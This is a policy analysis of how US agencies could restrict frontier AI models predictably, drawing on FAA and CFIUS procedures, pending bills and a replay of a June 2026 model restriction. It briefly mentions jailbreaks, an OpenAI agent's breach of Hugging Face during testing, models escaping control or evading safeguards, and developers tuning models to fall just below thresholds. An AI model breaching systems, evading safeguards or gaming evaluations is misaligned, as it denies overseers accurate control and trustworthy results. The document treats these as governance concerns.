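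## What would a stable framework have to contain?

A framework for access to frontier models is stable if companies and agencies can tell in advance how it may change and what they will have to do when it does. It doesn't have to keep them on good terms. Aviation regulators sometimes ground hundreds of airliners overnight, but airlines know who can give that order, for what reasons, and how to get their aircraft flying again. CAISI's testing agreements have lasted since 2024, but outsiders don't know what would end them.

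### Requirements drawn from the failures of 2026

1. A statute names the agency that may restrict a model or exclude a supplier, and limits its power. In June Commerce relied on a reading of export law that its own published opinions contradicted.
2. The government publishes the level of danger at which it will act. The June order instead defines covered models through classified benchmarks, as ML Strategies notes.
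3. The agency gives its reasons in writing. Lutnick's letter named two models without explaining what was wrong with them.
4. The company gets notice and time to fix the fault. An agency may skip this step only in an emergency, and its emergency order lapses on a fixed date unless the agency justifies it again. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June.
5. The agency uses the mildest measure that would work. In February the Pentagon could have ended a contract but designated the supplier a security risk.
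6. Users get time to switch. Businesses that had built Fable into their software lost it within hours.
7. Someone outside the agency reviews the decision within days. Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling on its section 4713 designation.
8. The same rules bind every developer whose model poses the same danger. The June letter applied to one company.
9. Contracts settle beforehand which uses they allow, who decides about uses nobody foresaw, and how the parties separate.

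Congress had already written some of this into section 4713. But according to the petition that The Vanguard USA quotes, the D.C. Circuit majority excused the Pentagon's missed steps as harmless. A new statute would therefore have to specify what happens when an agency skips a step, such as its order lapsing.

### How aviation regulators ground an aircraft

On 28 November 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order covering the Airbus A320 family. An A320 had pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots, and Airbus suspected that one of the flight-control computers was the cause. The order required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before flying the aircraft again (Federal Register, 2026).

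Such an order is an airworthiness directive, which eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* defines as a legally enforceable rule about an aircraft or its parts. The FAA can issue one if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three procedures of increasing speed. Normally the agency proposes a rule and considers comments before adopting it. If a fault is too urgent for that, the agency adopts the rule first and invites comments afterwards. In an emergency, it sends the order straight to the known owners.

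An emergency directive binds each owner who receives it. To bind everyone else, the FAA then publishes an identical rule, normally within 30 days, according to its *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. Publication took 38 days for the A320 directive. It took six days for an emergency directive on the MD-11, according to the dates given by the FAA (2025).

Unlike Lutnick's letter, the A320 directive gave airlines a clear way to get the restriction lifted. The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft on the US register and estimated that about 550 might need work, at three hours' labour and $255 each, plus parts. An airline could get a permit to fly an affected aircraft, without passengers and in no more than three flights, to a place where engineers could modify it. Anyone may also propose another fix or a different deadline under eCFR's *§ 39.19*. The FAA explained in the published rule why it had skipped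 the usual notice, and it invited comments until 19 February 2026.

The statute printed by GovInfo gives companies 60 days to challenge an FAA order in a federal appeals court. This process is too slow for an emergency. Congress created a quicker review for emergency orders that suspend or revoke a certificate, such as a pilot's licence. Its supporters wanted to give certificate holders due process "where now none exists", according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*.

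The FAA must state the facts behind an order. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §46105* lets it act without notice in an immediate emergency, but it must start a proceeding at once. The certificate holder then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether there is an emergency (NTSB, *How to file Emergency Appeals*). The board has five days to answer, and if it finds no emergency, the order is on hold (OpenJurist, *49 USC 44709*). This review does not cover airworthiness directives, but it suits an order aimed at a single company.

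Railway law adds a time limit. Under OpenJurist's *49 USC 20104*, an emergency order must describe the danger and explain how to obtain relief. If a company asks for a review and the government has not finished it within 30 days, the order lapses unless the transport secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. The FAA approves each aircraft design before airlines can use it, so a directive changes an existing approval, whereas no US agency licenses frontier models. Engineers can check that an airline has replaced a computer, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak cannot show that nobody will find another. Attackers could also use a detailed public account of a jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, which isn't a risk with a faulty flight computer. The government would therefore have to give the developer the full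 facts immediately and publish them later.

### How investment review handles a risk by agreement

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act sets its timetable. The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case reaches the president, he has 15 days to decide.

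The committee often lets a purchase go ahead under a mitigation agreement. The buyer might promise to keep foreign staff away from sensitive data, or to let the government approve its head of security. Before signing, the committee must analyse the risk and be satisfied that it can verify compliance. If the company breaks a promise, the committee can fine it, agree on a plan to correct the breach, or go to court. It may reopen an approved purchase only in limited cases, such as when a party gave false information or committed a material breach that no other remedy would adequately address. It must also review old agreements and end or change those it no longer needs.

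To take this form, Anthropic's promises of 30 June would have to be revised to state how many days of early access the government gets, who checks compliance, and what happens after a first breach. Lutnick could not then go straight from a missed deadline to a worldwide shutdown.

Courts cannot review a president's decision to block a purchase, but companies can challenge the process behind it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind-farm projects near a navy training site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A court could require the same for an AI developer without exposing classified evidence.

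A foreign buyer seeking the committee's permission can usually wait three months, but three months is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. The committee also keeps its agreements confidential, so other companies cannot learn from them. Some promises are also too hard to check. In its 2024 ruling on TikTok, the D.C. Circuit recorded that the government had rejected a draft agreement with the app's owner, ByteDance, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor compliance across some two billion lines of code. A frontier model's weights are numbers that nobody can read the way engineers read code, so an agreement about a model would have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

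### Settling disputed uses before signing

Neither regime deals with the February dispute, which was about what a customer could do with a working product. The phrase "all lawful uses" did not settle this because, as Amodei argued, the law permits some of the surveillance he wanted to rule out. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology took the same view of the law in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

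Congress could settle the matter for every supplier at once. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to do so. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track a US person inside the country, map that person's associations or compile a dossier on them. Exceptions include consent and specific, credible threats to military personnel or bases. The bill therefore addresses the analysis of bulk data, the issue over which the talks failed on 27 February.

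The bill would ban weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, with listed exceptions. One exception would let an autonomous weapon defend a base against drones, as in Emil Michael's example of a laser protecting sleeping soldiers, if an operator could step in and stop it. Before the weapon was fielded, the defence secretary would have to certify that it had passed legal review and realistic testing, and give Congress 30 days' notice.

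A national missile shield such as Golden Dome might not fit the exception, because the bill limits the exception to a defined area or a valuable asset. If it doesn't fit, the Pentagon would need a joint resolution naming the system. To speed approval, the bill removes the resolution from any committee that has not acted within 20 days and limits Senate debate to 10 hours. The approval would expire after three years.

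If this became law, Anthropic could probably accept "all lawful uses", since the law would forbid most of what the company refused to support. But Congress cannot foresee every use either. A contract could name one official on each side to decide new cases within a set number of hours, and let the Pentagon keep using the model for everything the contract did not exclude. An emergency exception would then not depend on reaching someone by telephone. If the two officials disagreed, either party could end the contract after an agreed handover period.

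### Do current proposals meet the requirements?

Commerce could publish a control for AI models through 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Mayer Brown suggested this on the day the June controls ended, as a way to show all developers what level of ability worries the government. Commerce used the category in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. A listing expires after a year unless Commerce extends it, which it can do twice. But a listing would not settle whether remote use of a model is an export. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these controls from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, so a company challenging one in court would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

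Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5601, one of several bills in Congress about the Pentagon's suppliers, on 29 September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. It would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has spent that much. They would have to report an acute national security risk within 72 hours. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) explains that they would have seven days to report material weaknesses or worrying model behaviour, and would have to recertify their information at least every 90 days.

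These reports would give the Pentagon better evidence, but neither account describes any limit on how it could use that evidence against the supplier. A company that reported a model evading its safeguards might give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. Section 833 of the defence act for 2026 takes a better approach. A contractor that promptly discloses a non-compliant item in its supply chain can qualify for a waiver if it follows a corrective plan and did not knowingly break the rules, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. The act also orders a common security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, which contract rules would then require suppliers to follow, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026).

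The 2027 defence bill is the most likely vehicle for change, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. The House version includes a programme to track AI incidents and weaknesses across the Pentagon and a framework for deploying new models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The bills also contain supply-chain risk frameworks (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment with voluntary security guidance for AI contractors, much like the guidance S. 5601 would require. By mid-October, the House had passed its bill and the Senate committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). At the start of December, members were still seeking tighter chip export controls in the bill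 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Other proposals would let the government stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises one that Anthropic drafted. The government could block a model only if it could foresee near-term harm that would cause losses above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

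Senate negotiators have discussed a similar role for the courts, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Their draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. In September, the negotiators had not decided how much power the government should have over releases.

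The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would have excluded Fable 5, which was three days old when Commerce restricted it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although it followed an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face that began in such a test.

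The states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws make developers more predictable, but no state can control how Commerce or the Pentagon uses its powers. Congress may also override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting requirements, while a later outline from its co-sponsor Lori Trahan would keep stricter state laws.

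Two companies have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators who already know a model could check an alarming claim far more quickly than officials new to it. But they work at the company's invitation and cannot overrule the company or the government.

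The grades in the table apply to each proposal as a whole. The third column combines written reasons, notice, graduated measures, transition periods and the expiry of emergency orders.

| Proposal | Clear scope and thresholds | Reasons, time and expiry | Prompt outside review | Equal treatment | Settles disputed uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published export category | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
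| AI provisions in the House defence bill | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| S. 5601, on reporting by suppliers | For reports only | No | No | Among large suppliers | No |
| Gillibrand's June bill | For military uses | No, for suppliers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Partly | Yes | Among large developers | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | Undecided | Probably | Undecided | No |
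| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, with gaps | Partly | Ordinary courts | Among large developers | No |
| State laws | For developers' duties | No | Illinois audits only | Among large developers | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Varies by agreement | No | Evidence, not rulings | No | No |

No proposal meets every requirement. Anthropic's draft would limit shutdowns and Gillibrand's June bill would settle the rules for military use, so these two complement each other best. Neither clearly limits the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, which caused the year's longest dispute. Bills to codify CAISI would help indirectly by giving a court or agency a more secure source of technical advice.

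Democrats will control both chambers from January, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain. The September accord, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary, left open the possibility of later regulation.

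### The June case under these rules

Suppose Congress had given Commerce a clear power to restrict dangerous models, along with the deadlines from transport law. A company could ask for a review within 48 hours, a judge would have five days to decide whether there was an emergency, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless Commerce renewed it with fresh reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rules would have required |
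| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Before the launch, the government records its test results and any objection |
| 11 June | Amazon called officials in the evening | Amazon gives its evidence to Anthropic and CAISI together, and testing starts that night |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. | Commerce either gives Anthropic a deadline to fix the flaw or issues a limited emergency order with its reasons |
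| 13–14 June | Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington | Anthropic has until 5:21 p.m. on 14 June to ask for a review |
| 15–19 June | Talks began at Commerce | A judge hears both sides and rules by 19 June |
| 26 June | Some partners got Mythos 5 back | Partners have kept Mythos throughout, unless Commerce showed a separate danger |
| 30 June–1 July | Commerce lifted the controls and Fable returned | If the order still stands, Commerce lifts it once the fix passes the agreed test |
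| 12 July | No restriction remained | An order still in force lapses unless Commerce renews it |

Much would have depended on what CAISI did on the night of 11 June. Anthropic later found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. CAISI could have begun that comparison as soon as it had Amazon's prompts, because several of the other models were publicly available. If the results had come back by Friday afternoon, officials would have known that the reported behaviour was not unique to Fable. Under the equal-treatment rule, they could not then have based an order on that behaviour alone unless it also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

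Officials could still have argued that someone might extend the jailbreak to Fable's more dangerous abilities. That would have justified an order while they checked, but perhaps not a complete shutdown. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones unlock only work that its safeguards block as a precaution, narrow ones unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A graduated rule could set a deadline for fixing a minor jailbreak, limit the affected function for a narrow one, and take the model offline for a universal one.

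A temporary limit on Fable might have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8, which already received the requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. Programmers would have lost the new model's help, and some attackers might have disguised their requests. But people using Fable to write reports or analyse contracts could have carried on, and businesses would have had time to prepare for a wider restriction. A standard severity scale, like the one Anthropic proposed afterwards, would have helped officials choose a response.

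The rules might not have brought Fable back much sooner. If a judge had found no emergency on 19 June, users could have had the full model 12 days earlier. But CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so a cautious judge might well have left the order in place. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because Commerce lifted the actual controls after 18 days. Mythos users would have benefited most clearly, since the reported flaw was in safeguards that applied to Fable.

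A stable framework would have needed a separate process for the White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Commerce could have shown a judge the classified evidence in private and asked for limits on that group's access. Without such evidence, it could not have used the suspicion to justify a worldwide order.

### Speed, gaming, capture and military choice

An attacker may need only hours, which is a serious problem for any system that makes officials get permission before they act. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but they would find it harder to do so overnight, on classified evidence about a technology few of them know. Aviation law mostly avoids this delay by letting the agency act first and defend its decision afterwards. The FAA issued its A320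 directive the same day as its European counterpart.

An agency that can act before review in an emergency will be tempted to call every problem an emergency. Quick review discourages this only if the reviewer is willing to overrule officials, and the D.C. Circuit's treatment of Hegseth's decision suggests that some judges would not be. A judge could also wrongly lift an order after five days, which would give attackers the model back, and no later ruling could undo what they did with it.

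A developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. Keeping the test questions secret reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A vaguer description of the threshold would also be harder to game, but developers would learn little from it.

Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties is hard to game because it describes harm rather than a test score, but it is also hard to apply. On 12 June, nobody could have said with confidence whether the jailbreak would lead to that much harm. Officials would still need a way to estimate the harm, and developers would dispute the estimate.

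Large companies may also shape the rules in their own favor. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley opposed letting AI companies write their own regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Anthropic's draft gives some basis for his concern, because it would let no agency except Commerce suspend a model. That would suit Anthropic, which has already fought two departments.

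But secret rules favour large companies too, as Stan (2026) argued about the August framework in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. If the government published the framework, smaller developers could at least object. Few of them could match a large developer's lawyers and engineers, though, and the government depends on experts from the companies it regulates. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. That will probably make the government more dependent on those experts.

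The Pentagon would object that a military must be free to choose its suppliers, sometimes for reasons it cannot publish. The requirements leave it most of that freedom. It could decline to buy Claude, or let a contract end, without proving that Anthropic was dangerous. But it would have to justify an exclusion that extended to other companies' contracts, and a judge could examine classified reasons in private.

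This answer works less well for subcontractors. The Pentagon has good reason to make sure that no part of a weapon depends on a supplier it distrusts, and in wartime its officials may not have time to defend each exclusion in court. A transition period could also leave soldiers relying on that supplier, although the Pentagon chose a six-month phase-out for Claude. Gillibrand's bill could also be too slow in wartime. It would give elected lawmakers rather than a company the final say over autonomous weapons, as Michael's argument about accountability seems to require, but a commander who needed an unlisted kind of weapon would have to wait for Congress to vote.
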